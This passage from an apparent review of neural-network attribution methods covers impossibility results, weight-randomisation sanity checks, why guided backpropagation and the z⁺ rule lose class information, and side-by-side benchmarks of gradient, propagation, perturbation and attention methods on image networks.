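The theorem concerns the worst case, and the methods might do better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image, and explained 20 test inputs per network. They tested how well each method's attributions predicted whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. In almost every case, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing. On the tabular data,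 gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME were sometimes much better. On the images, where each feature was a single pixel, no method did much better than guessing.

Both tasks concern small changes, which suits local methods. Complete methods measure something else, and the score of 2 for q correctly describes how q's output differs between 0 and 2. People often read such a score as advice about what to change, and the experiments are good evidence against that reading.

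Several options remain despite the theorem. For linear models, the usual methods all recover the right answer. The gradient also recovers it for a sufficiently small change to any model that has a gradient at that point. For larger changes, the user can run the model on many altered inputs. If the output never changes faster than the input, five random trials have a 92% chance of detecting whether moving one feature by up to 0.05 can change the output by 0.01. For ten features at once, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a 90% chance requires roughly 20,000 runs, because the number grows exponentially with the number of features.

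The theorem doesn't compare methods with each other, and it doesn't apply to the gradient, which isn't complete. Sarpong and Commey summarise it too broadly, as showing that no method can satisfy a short list of reasonable properties, so that disagreement between methods is unavoidable.

### Axioms as evidence of faithfulness

In their 2025 survey, Deng and colleagues argue that such principles can show that a method is unfaithful but cannot verify that it is faithful. The evenly spread heatmap that Montavon and colleagues describe supports the second point. If every feature gets an equal share of f(x) − f(x′), the scores satisfy completeness, sensitivity (a), implementation invariance, linearity and symmetry. Only sensitivity (b) rules them out, so counting the axioms a method satisfies is a poor way to choose one.

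How strongly a broken axiom counts against a method depends on the axiom. Breaking sensitivity (b) is strong evidence against a method, because it means giving credit to a feature that cannot affect the output. The evidence is much weaker when a method breaks completeness. Occlusion does so, for example, yet each of its scores is exactly the change in output from removing one feature.

Implementation invariance lies somewhere in between. A faithful explanation should arguably reflect how a network computes its output, in which case A and B deserve different scores. This argument doesn't fully defend the z⁺ rule, because the rule's scores for B leave out the neuron that subtracts x1 and so don't describe B's computation.

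Deng and colleagues also list methods that violate principles and advise caution in using them. The list is uneven because they test each family against its own principles. LRP-ε has two violations and gradient × input has one, although the two methods are nearly equivalent in ReLU networks. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule and LIME are listed for failing Lundberg and Lee's requirements, which include consistency, their requirement about changes to the network. Integrated Gradients is not listed, although it fails consistency too according to Sarpong and Commey, because Deng and colleagues apply that requirement only to the feature additive family.

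## Does a method's family predict whether it reflects the network?

Axioms can rule a method out, but satisfying them doesn't show that its scores depend on what a network has learned. A more direct check is to destroy what the network learned and compute the heatmap again. If the heatmap hardly changes, it can't have been explaining how the network reached its output.

### Randomising the weights

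Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests of this kind. In the first, they replaced trained weights with random ones, working from the output to the input, and compared the heatmap at each stage with the original. In the second, they trained a new network on the same images with shuffled labels. This network can memorise its training images, but it classifies new ones no better than chance, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

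They ran the tests on Inception v3 and on smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They compared heatmaps using rank correlation and SSIM, which measures how alike two images look and equals 1 for identical images.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the maps from guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM. For gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, the result depends on whether the comparison includes the signs of the attribution values. After Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights in several blocks of Inception v3, the outline of a bird was still visible, and the rank correlation without signs stayed high. With signs, it fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. Both methods multiply by the pixel values, so the image remains visible even when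 the gradient is noise.

The heatmaps from guided backpropagation also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses neither a model nor training data.

Sixt and colleagues later confirmed that a bug in the original code had kept the guided backpropagation maps identical even when the early layers changed. With the bug fixed, the maps do respond to changes in the early layers and are insensitive only to the later ones. Adebayo and colleagues did not test LRP.

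### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) proved in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that guided backpropagation approximately copies the input in a simple random network. The network has one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a fully connected layer that outputs the class scores, with all weights drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero.

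Each filter in the convolutional layer looks at one small patch of the image at a time, and it fires if the weighted sum of the patch is positive. Guided backpropagation adds up the weights of the filters that fired and that also received a positive signal from the class score. Suppose a patch has two pixels with values (2, 1), and eight filters point in evenly spread directions: (±1, 0), (0, ±1) and (±1, ±1). Four of them fire:

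```
filters that fire on (2, 1):   (1, 0)   (0, 1)   (1, 1)   (1, −1)
sum of their weights:          (3, 1)
```

The sum points in nearly the same direction as the patch because the filters that fire all have a positive dot product with the patch, and their components perpendicular to it largely cancel. With many random filters, the match becomes almost exact.

The class affects the result only through the signals passed back from the layer above. In a random network, about half of these signals are positive, and they are unrelated to the directions of the filters. Guided backpropagation therefore adds up a random half of the filters that fired, and the sum still points towards the patch. Another class selects a different half with nearly the same sum. The ordinary gradient also includes the filters with negative signals, which cancel the others and leave noise.

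Deconvolution ignores whether a filter fired, so its filters point in all directions and the result is noise again. If the network has max-pooling, a layer that passes on only the largest value in each small region, then deconvolution redraws the image too, though less accurately. This happens because pooling mostly selects values from filters that fired, a selection that deconvolution doesn't make itself.

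The copy is good only if there are many filters relative to the size of the patch. For patches of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand filters are enough for an error below 0.1. In a fully connected network, every neuron takes the whole image as input, and even 70,000 hidden neurons produced a worse copy than 64 convolutional filters.

The argument is only approximate for trained networks, because their filters respond to particular patterns, such as edges. Patches without those patterns drop out, so the copy is partial. The experiments support this account. Nie and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a kind of fur hat. The gradient map changed a lot, while the maps from guided backpropagation and deconvolution barely changed. Randomising only the fully connected layers also left the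 guided backpropagation map almost the same.

### Why the z⁺ rule forgets the class

Sixt and colleagues found a different cause in the case of the z⁺ rule. A propagation method computes its heatmap as a product of matrices, M₁·M₂·…·Mₙ·v, where M₁ belongs to the layer nearest the input and v holds the starting relevance of the chosen class. Under the z⁺ rule, none of these matrices has a negative entry.

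Multiplying a non-negative vector by such a matrix gives a sum of the matrix's columns with non-negative weights, so the result's direction lies between those of the columns. Each additional layer narrows the range of possible directions. Sixt and colleagues prove that the product approaches a rank-one matrix, in which all columns point the same way. Any starting vector then gives the same pattern, and the class can change only the pattern's overall size.

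Three layers with the same small matrix are enough to see the effect:

```
M = [2  1]        M³ = [13  8]
    [1  1]             [ 8  5]

                    class A, v = (1, 0)      class B, v = (0, 1)
after one layer:    (2, 1)    67% and 33%    (1, 1)   50% and 50%
after three:        (13, 8)   62% and 38%    (8, 5)   62% and 38%
```

Before rounding, the first shares after three layers are 61.9% and 61.5%. The totals, 21 and 13, still differ, but software usually rescales a heatmap before displaying it. (The columns of M would each add up to 1 under the z⁺ rule, but the argument needs only non-negative entries.)

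A single negative entry can prevent this:

```
N = [2  −1]       N³ = [3  −6]
    [1   1]            [6  −3]
```

Class A now gives (3, 6) and class B gives (−6, −3). The signs differ, and so do the proportions, since ignoring signs, the second input has the larger score for class A and the first has the larger score for class B. But negative entries don't always make the proportions differ this much. If both off-diagonal entries of M are −1, the cube has the columns (13, −8) and (−8, 5), which are almost the same pattern with the signs reversed.

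The theorem requires the matrices to converge to a limit that has no zero columns and no two columns at right angles. Convolutions with 1 by 1 filters break the second condition because they never mix different positions in the image, so the patterns converge separately at each position. Overlapping 3 by 3 filters mix positions, though more slowly than fully connected layers. Even a fully converged heatmap depends on the image and the early layers, which is probably why it can still look sensible.

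#### Which methods escaped

Sixt and colleagues tested the methods on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a six-layer network for tiny images, using 200 images. They first compared heatmaps for the correct class and a random class, without changing any weights. The SSIM was very close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. On VGG-16, the z⁺ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph were nearly identical.

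They also replaced the relevance at an upper layer with two random vectors, propagated both towards the input and measured the cosine similarity of the results. A similarity of 1 means that two vectors point the same way. Nearly every modified backpropagation method reached at least 0.99. In the six-layer network, the median for the z⁺ rule was above 0.999999, so the problem doesn't require a very deep network.

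Only LRP-0 and DeepLIFT did not converge. LRP-0 avoids convergence because it equals gradient × input in ReLU networks. DeepLIFT avoids it because positive and negative contributions influence each other during the backward pass. When Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction, DeepLIFT converged too. They argue that perturbation methods and methods based on the true gradient can't have this problem, since they don't alter the backward pass.

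LRP-αβ with α = 2 and β = 1 converged even though its matrices contain negative entries. With α = 5 and β = 4, convergence was weaker on VGG-16 but still considerable on ResNet-50. Larger values of α and β avoid convergence but produce noisy heatmaps.

Sixt and colleagues also tested the usual practice of combining rules, with LRP-0 in the fully connected layers and LRP-αβ in the convolutional ones. On VGG-16, which has three fully connected layers, randomising the weights changed the heatmap, but mostly in how bright each region was. The details within each region stayed the same. The combination did not solve the problem on ResNet-50, which has only one fully connected layer.

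*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) also reports that LRP maps on VGG-16 still showed the structure of a bird after several blocks had random weights.

### The reply from LRP's developers

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), several of whom helped invent LRP, dispute what the weight-randomisation test measures. They started from a conflict between two kinds of test. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did poorly on weight randomisation, but clearly beat the gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients on a test that blurs the highest-scoring regions and measures the drop in the output.

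Their first objection is that noise can pass the test. SSIM depends on how two heatmaps vary together, so it is close to zero for two unrelated patterns of noise. A method that returned fresh random scores every time would therefore get an almost perfect result. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, so they may do well because of that resemblance rather than because they reflect the network.

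The second objection is that randomising the top of a network leaves much of it intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no weights above them can make the grass affect the output, so a faithful heatmap should leave it blank before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. For example, one of two equally large groups of neurons might have activations ten times as strong as the other's. If the stronger group's total contribution under random weights is positive, the weaker group has only about a 3% chance of matching or exceeding it, according to Binder and colleagues' formula.

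Skip connections preserve even more, because they carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores remained strongly correlated with the originals. The LRP map also hardly changed, as a faithful map should in that case.

These are good reasons not to rank methods by their SSIM scores. But Binder and colleagues accept the test as a yes-or-no check of whether randomisation affects the explanation at all, and in the version they published in 2023, they warn only against treating it as a primary criterion.

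The objections are also much weaker against the rank-one argument. Comparing two classes involves no random weights, so neither surviving activations nor skip connections can explain why the z⁺ maps for a cat and a spaniel match. Noise could explain why the gradient's maps differ, but not why the z⁺ maps are the same.

A method can do well in the blurring test even if its heatmap would be the same for any class. ImageNet photographs mostly show one object, so blurring that object lowers the score of the correct class.

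### Later attempts to settle it

The result of a randomisation test also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) trained one network to recognise a shape and another to recognise a digit, using images that contained two objects. Both the gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and both passed the test. This doesn't necessarily contradict Nie and colleagues, because a network that never has to recognise digits may filter them out in its early layers, and a partial copy of the image would then leave them out too.

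In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) proposed two fixes for the test. One averages over samples to reduce the effect of noise, and the other avoids similarity measures.

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, give a single explanation for the behavior of guided backpropagation, RectGrad, the z⁺ rule and deep Taylor decomposition. All four discard negative terms during the backward pass, so what remains comes from weights that point in the same direction as the activations of the layer below. Over many layers, this makes the heatmap look more like the input. This happens even with random weights, provided they point evenly in all directions.

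Zheng and colleagues checked this against the earlier theories on VGG-16. Weights that were spread evenly over directions but not normally distributed reproduced the input as well as normally distributed weights did, so the proof by Nie and colleagues doesn't need to assume a normal distribution. Zheng and colleagues also propagated only the strongest 10% or only the weakest 10% of the active neurons in a layer. Both gave the same heatmap from the higher layers, which counts against Binder and colleagues' emphasis on strong activations.

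Zheng and colleagues' test of the rank-one theory is less convincing. They deleted most of the weights in the top layers instead of randomising them, and the heatmaps lost much of their content. They take this as evidence against Sixt and colleagues, who they say predict no change. But deleting so many weights is likely to create the zero columns or unconnected columns that the theorem excludes.

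### Why the surveys disagree about LRP

In their 2025 survey, Deng and colleagues judge that LRP-αβ and deep Taylor decomposition fail two principles, output sensitivity and parameter sensitivity. These require a heatmap to change with the output it explains and with the network's weights. Sarpong and Commey mark LRP as passing, and give guided backpropagation as their example of a modified rule that fails the sanity checks.

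Each verdict is right for some LRP rules. LRP-0 passes and the z⁺ rule fails, so a single entry for "LRP" can't be correct. Deng and colleagues' verdict is more useful because it names the rules. But they overstate the result for guided backpropagation and deconvolution by writing that these methods "only recover input images", since Nie and colleagues claim partial recovery for trained networks.

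### The family or the rule

Sorted into the seven families that Deng and colleagues define by formula, the methods from these experiments come out as follows.

| Family | Responds to the class and the later layers | Largely ignores them |
|---|---|---|
| Modified gradient | plain gradient, SmoothGrad | guided backpropagation, deconvolution |
| Gradient × input | Grad-CAM; gradient × input and Integrated Gradients if the signs are kept | none |
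| Layer-wise backpropagation | LRP-0, DeepLIFT | z⁺ rule, LRP-αβ with α = 2, deep Taylor decomposition, excitation backpropagation, RectGrad |

A method's family predicts whether it reflects the network only for gradient × input. The other two families contain some methods that reflect the network and some that don't, so a user who knows only that a heatmap comes from a propagation method can't tell whether it would look different for another class.

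The second set of families, based on rewritten formulas, is a better predictor. Its non-negative family contains most of the methods in the right-hand column. However, it also includes DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule, although DeepLIFT did not converge, and it leaves out LRP-αβ with α = 2, which did. Guided backpropagation belongs to this family too, although its matrices contain negative weights and the rank-one proof doesn't cover it.

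The rank-one argument also applies beyond propagation methods. Attention rollout multiplies matrices without negative entries, so it should lose information in the same way. In the earlier two-layer example, rollout attributed 66% of the first position's final vector and 17% of the second's to the first input token. With twelve identical layers, the shares would be about 34% and 33%, so rollout would give almost the same attributions for both positions. Real attention matrices differ from layer to layer, which may slow this convergence.

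How a rule treats negative quantities is therefore the best predictor. Rules that discard them tend to lose information about the class, whichever family a survey puts them in. The network also matters, since the usual combination of LRP rules kept some information about the class on VGG-16 but much less on ResNet-50. A user can check a particular combination by computing a second heatmap for a class that the image doesn't show. This takes one more backward pass and no random weights. If the two heatmaps match, neither explains why the network chose one class over the other.

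## Which family does best when methods are tested side by side?

A heatmap can change with the class and still rank the pixels badly, so researchers compare the rankings by running several methods on the same network and grading the results. Which family does best depends largely on the test. Propagation methods often lead when the test involves deleting pixels, while perturbation methods can lead when it involves locating an object.

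### What the tests reward

The deletion test removes features in order of their scores, highest first, and records the output after each step. A good ranking should make the output fall quickly, so a small area under the curve is better. The insertion test starts from an empty input and adds features in the same order, so a large area is better. For the example network at (2, 1), with removed inputs set to zero:

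```
             deletion       area     insertion      area
x1 first:    5 → 1 → 0      3.5      0 → 6 → 5      8.5
x2 first:    5 → 6 → 0      8.5      0 → 1 → 5      3.5
```

Both tests use only the order of the features, so they give the same score to the attributions (6, −1), (5, 0) and (4, 1), which all rank x1 first. The tests therefore can't show whether x2 raised or lowered the output.

Deletion tests may favour perturbation methods because both remove features and measure the change in output. If occlusion and the test use the same replacement value, occlusion's top feature is by definition the one whose removal lowers the output most, so no other method can do better on the first deletion. Occlusion can still do worse on later deletions, as it did on the handwritten zero that Ancona and colleagues examined. The objection that perturbation methods give the network unfamiliar inputs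 also applies to deletion tests.

Retraining is one answer to that objection. In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed deleting each method's top-ranked pixels from every training image, training a new network on the result and measuring how much accuracy it loses. Because the new network was trained on images with gaps, a loss of accuracy should mean that the deleted pixels carried information. Many popular methods did no better than a random ranking. Only SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy gradients, beat it.

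But retraining tests what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels, which may differ from what the original network used. Suppose x2 is always half of x1 in the data. Deleting either input then doesn't reduce a retrained network's accuracy, even if the original relied entirely on one of them. The test probably favours methods that mark whole regions, since a few surviving pixels can often supply the same information as their deleted neighbours. The shape of the deleted region can also reveal the class. Every method needs its own round of training, so this test takes by far the most computation.

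Localisation tests check whether the attribution scores fall on the right object, usually inside a hand-drawn outline. But a network may rely on the background, like the one that used snow to tell wolves from huskies. A faithful heatmap would then highlight the background and do worse on the test.

Composed images reduce this problem. Researchers paste four photographs of different classes into a two-by-two grid, ask for an explanation of one class and measure the share of positive scores in that class's quarter. A method that returns the same heatmap for all four classes averages exactly 25%, because its four shares add up to 100%. The test should therefore expose the z⁺ rule's weakness at distinguishing classes. It suits coarse methods such as Grad-CAM, which only have to find the right quarter. The grid may also be unlike anything in the training data.

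With synthetic data, researchers write the function that produces the answers, so they know what each input contributes. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* describes a 2022 benchmark by Mamalakis and colleagues whose function is a sum of separate functions, one for each input. This design favors complete methods with a suitable baseline over the plain gradient, which measures sensitivity instead of contribution. Because the function has no interactions, the benchmark doesn't test the hardest question, which is how to divide a joint effect like the example network's −2 among the inputs.

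### Disagreement between methods and between measures

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022), an early large comparison, tested LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods on four tasks. According to Sarpong and Commey, the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

Methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. For example, the gradient and gradient × input can rank the same features in opposite orders because they measure different things.

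In 2024, Klein and colleagues published LATEC, a benchmark that evaluates 17 attribution methods with 20 measures across several types of network and input. They warned that rankings can easily be unreliable when the measures conflict. Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines from the data, ranked highest, although related studies had left it out.

Stassin, Corduant and colleagues (2023) examined the conflict between measures in *Explainability and Evaluation of Vision Transformers*. They used more than a dozen gradient, perturbation and attention methods, but no pure version of LRP, to explain a vision transformer's output for 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They then scored the heatmaps with 14 measures, including six of faithfulness, three of robustness to small changes in the image and three of conciseness.

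Only two of the 14 measures ranked the methods alike, and these were the average and the maximum of the same quantity. The six faithfulness measures ranked the methods differently. The 2020 method of Chefer, Gur and Wolf came second on two robustness measures and second to last on the third.

Some of these rankings rest on tiny differences. On one faithfulness measure, the averages of all the methods were within 0.029 of each other. When Stassin and colleagues used it to compare two versions of one attention method, the same version won on only 54% of the images, barely above chance. As a check, they also graded random scores, which did best on one of the conciseness measures and on the weight-randomisation measure, which rewards any heatmap that changes.

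Stassin and colleagues probably added to the disagreement by counting a larger area under the curve as better when they deleted pixels, the reverse of the usual reading. This made random scores look unfaithful. They would have looked good on the usual reading, perhaps because deleting pixels scattered all over a photograph quickly damages it everywhere. Reversing this ranking might bring it closer to some of the other five rankings, but it wouldn't explain why those five disagree.

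### Four families on three image networks

*Playing the network backward* compares all four families on the transformer ViT-B/16 and the convolutional networks VGG-16 and ResNet-50. The test set has 565 ImageNet photographs with outlines of the main object. The table shows results for the transformer:

- Share on object is the fraction of the total score, ignoring signs, that falls inside the outline.
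- Top pixel is how often the highest-scoring pixel lies on the object.
- Deletion is the average logit over the first fifth of the deletion steps, so lower is better.
- Noise is the largest relative change in the heatmap when the researchers add slight noise to the image. Lower is better here too.

| Method | Family | Share on object | Top pixel | Deletion | Noise | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
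| Plain gradient | gradient | 0.411 | 0.361 | 8.08 | 1.290 | 0.02 |
| SmoothGrad | gradient | 0.517 | 0.706 | 7.02 | 0.597 | 1.12 |
| LRP-γ | propagation | 0.644 | 0.873 | 6.64 | 0.300 | 0.08 |
| AttnLRP | propagation | 0.644 | 0.855 | 6.43 | 0.456 | 0.10 |
| LRP-αβ | propagation | 0.509 | 0.724 | 6.97 | 0.166 | 0.10 |
| The paper's new variant of LRP-αβ | propagation | 0.711 | 0.825 | 7.48 | 0.729 | 0.17 |
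| Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020 | attention and LRP | 0.615 | 0.878 | 7.60 | 1.062 | 0.15 |
| Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021 | attention | 0.533 | 0.743 | 7.62 | 0.525 | 0.03 |
| KernelSHAP | perturbation | 0.565 | 0.961 | 7.50 | 0.897 | 6.71 |

A different method leads in each of the four quality columns. Three of the four leaders are propagation methods, but no propagation method does well on everything.

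KernelSHAP's lead on the top-pixel test comes partly from how the test handles ties. KernelSHAP gives every pixel in a patch the same score, and the test counts a hit if any of the pixels tied for the top score lies on the object. When the researchers picked one of the tied pixels at random instead, KernelSHAP lost its lead.

KernelSHAP did worse than all the LRP rules on the deletion test, even though it should have had an advantage because it and the test both replace missing pixels with the image's average. One likely reason is that the test ignores the signs of the scores, so it removes a patch with a large negative score early, even though removing it should raise the output. Another likely reason is that KernelSHAP divided each photograph into only about 80 patches.

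The new variant has the best score for share on object, but the researchers tried 672 settings for it on the transformer and at most 54 for any method from outside the paper. They also chose the settings in the table for localisation. To check for overfitting, they kept the variant's settings for a second dataset, Pascal VOC, and re-tuned the other methods. The variant still led, with 0.459 against 0.413 for the best existing method. It therefore does seem to match object outlines better, but its deletion score is worse than that of ordinary LRP-αβ, and a heatmap that sharpens around the object may leave out background that the network used.

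A low noise score isn't always a good sign either, because a method that always returned the same heatmap would get a perfect one. LRP-αβ's heatmaps changed least under noise, but they also changed least when the researchers randomised the transformer's weights. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* adds that near a tipping point in the weather, a tiny change in the input can have a large effect, so the explanation should change too.

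### Differences between and within families

On the transformer, share on object varies about as much within families as between them. Excluding the paper's own variants, family averages range from 0.47 for gradient methods to 0.60 for propagation methods. Individual scores range from 0.51 to 0.64 in the propagation family and, in the attention family, from 0.45 for rollout to 0.62 for the 2020 method of Chefer, Gur and Wolf, which also uses LRP and gradients.

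A single setting can affect results more than the choice of family. Raising the temperature of the new variant from 0.3 to 1 lowered the share of its attribution that fell on the object from 0.723 to 0.461. That drop is larger than the gap between the plain gradient and LRP-γ.

Deletion separates the families better. On the transformer, every established LRP rule beat every method from the other families, although SmoothGrad came within 0.05 of the weakest rule. The families overlap on VGG-16, where SmoothGrad scored 9.24, ahead of DeepLIFT at 9.32 and LRP-αβ at 9.49. LRP-γ beat every other method there with a score of 7.89 when it used the settings that the researchers chose for deletion, but it scored 10.07 and lost to SmoothGrad with the settings they chose for localisation.

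Changing the measure can also reverse a ranking, even when both measures delete parts of the image. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM did worse than the plain gradient when the researchers deleted pixels in order of score, about 520 at a time, with an average logit of 6.15 against 5.91 (lower is better). When they deleted patches of 39 by 39 pixels, Grad-CAM did clearly better, at 4.34 against 5.03. Grad-CAM's map is smooth and coarse, which suits patches, while the gradient's highest scores are scattered over many single pixels.

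The evidence supports a modest preference for LRP rules on image classifiers if the aim is to find pixels whose removal lowers the output. LRP rules did best in the deletion tests on all three networks, and again for the transformer on Pascal VOC. But a user still has to choose the rule and its settings, and the tests don't measure whether the attributions have the right signs.

### Cost

Families differ most clearly in speed, although speed also varies within them. On the transformer, LRP-γ took 0.08 seconds per image. KernelSHAP took 6.71 seconds, over 80 times as long, and had a worse deletion score. SmoothGrad, which averages 50 gradients, took 1.12 seconds. The paper also tested a version of its new propagation variant that averages over 50 transformed copies of the image. This version took 8.66 seconds, longer than KernelSHAP.

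Running times are hard to compare across studies because they depend on the software. Stassin and colleagues report that occlusion with 16-by-16-pixel patches took 16 minutes per image on their transformer, while most of their other methods took less than a second. Removing each patch once needs only 197 runs of the network, which should take seconds on a graphics processor, so the 16 minutes probably reflects the implementation.

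### A network that imitates known equations

Lorenz-63 is a chaotic system of three equations, originally a simplified model of convection. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* trains a small ReLU network to forecast the system's three variables a short time ahead. Because the equations are known, the researchers can use them instead of the network to calculate how each variable really affects the forecast.

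There is no single correct attribution even here, so they calculate three references:

- The first is the derivative of the true system, to match the plain gradient.
- The second multiplies that derivative by the current state, to match gradient × input and LRP.
- The third averages the derivative along a path from a baseline and multiplies by the change, to match Integrated Gradients and Shapley values.

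At 500 states of the system, the methods came closest to the references designed for them. Excluding LRP with the z⁺ rule, score sizes correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching reference and only 0.19 to 0.33 with the others. The signs of the scores depended less on the choice of reference, with agreement of 0.90 to 1.00 for the matching reference and 0.65 to 0.76 for the others.

These groups cut across the usual families. Integrated Gradients groups with Shapley values, which are computed by perturbing the input, rather than with the plain gradient. LRP-ε groups with gradient × input. The methods group more by what they compare the input with than by how they compute attributions. In one exception, replacing LRP-ε with the z⁺ rule in just one layer lowered the correlation with gradient × input from 0.95 to 0.68.

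The high matching scores are weaker evidence than they appear, because each reference applies the method's own formula to the true derivative. A low score can also come from errors in the network rather than the method. This network's forecasts explained 99.99% of the variance overall, but its attributions often departed most from the references where it forecast best. In calm regions of the system, many wrong derivatives still produce good forecasts. If the network had learned one of these, a faithful method would reflect it correctly and score poorly as a result.

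### Agreement with human gaze

Stefani and colleagues compared heatmaps with eye-tracking records of people looking at the same images. They used chest X-rays and photographs of birds and faces, and tested three networks: ResNet-50, a vision transformer, and Vision Mamba, which reads an image as a sequence of patches and keeps a running summary. The table gives the average correlation between heatmap and gaze on the test images. MambaLRP is a version of LRP for Mamba networks.

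| Method | Network | Birds | X-rays | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | ResNet-50 | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| Ablation-CAM | ResNet-50 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Score-CAM | ResNet-50 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020 | Vision transformer | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| MambaLRP | Vision Mamba | 0.13 | −0.01 | −0.11 |

These figures can't rank the families, because each kind of network was tested with its own methods. MambaLRP's low scores could come from the method, the network or both. The three methods on ResNet-50 allow a fairer comparison. Grad-CAM uses gradients and Ablation-CAM removes channels, yet their maps match gaze equally well on birds and faces. On X-rays, Ablation-CAM differs more from Score-CAM, the other perturbation method, than from Grad-CAM.

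The ranking here also depends on the measure. Stefani and colleagues also treated each heatmap as a probability distribution and measured its overlap with the gaze map. By that measure MambaLRP did best on the X-rays, with a similarity of 0.82, although its correlation with gaze was about zero. Its heatmap covered much the same area as the radiologist's gaze, but its high and low scores didn't match where the radiologist looked more or less. All the X-ray gaze data came from one radiologist.

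Stefani and colleagues say that resembling human gaze doesn't make a method better. People viewing the faces looked mostly at the nose and around the eyes, while the heatmaps for ResNet-50 were strongest around the mouth and cheeks. If the network does recognise expressions from the mouth, a faithful heatmap has to differ from the gaze map.

Closer agreement with gaze doesn't mean a network is more accurate, either. On the X-rays, Stefani and colleagues trained one transformer in full and another with most of its weights frozen. Freezing raised the overlap with gaze from 0.48 to 0.65 but lowered accuracy from 81% to 74% and the correlation with gaze from 0.16 to −0.04.
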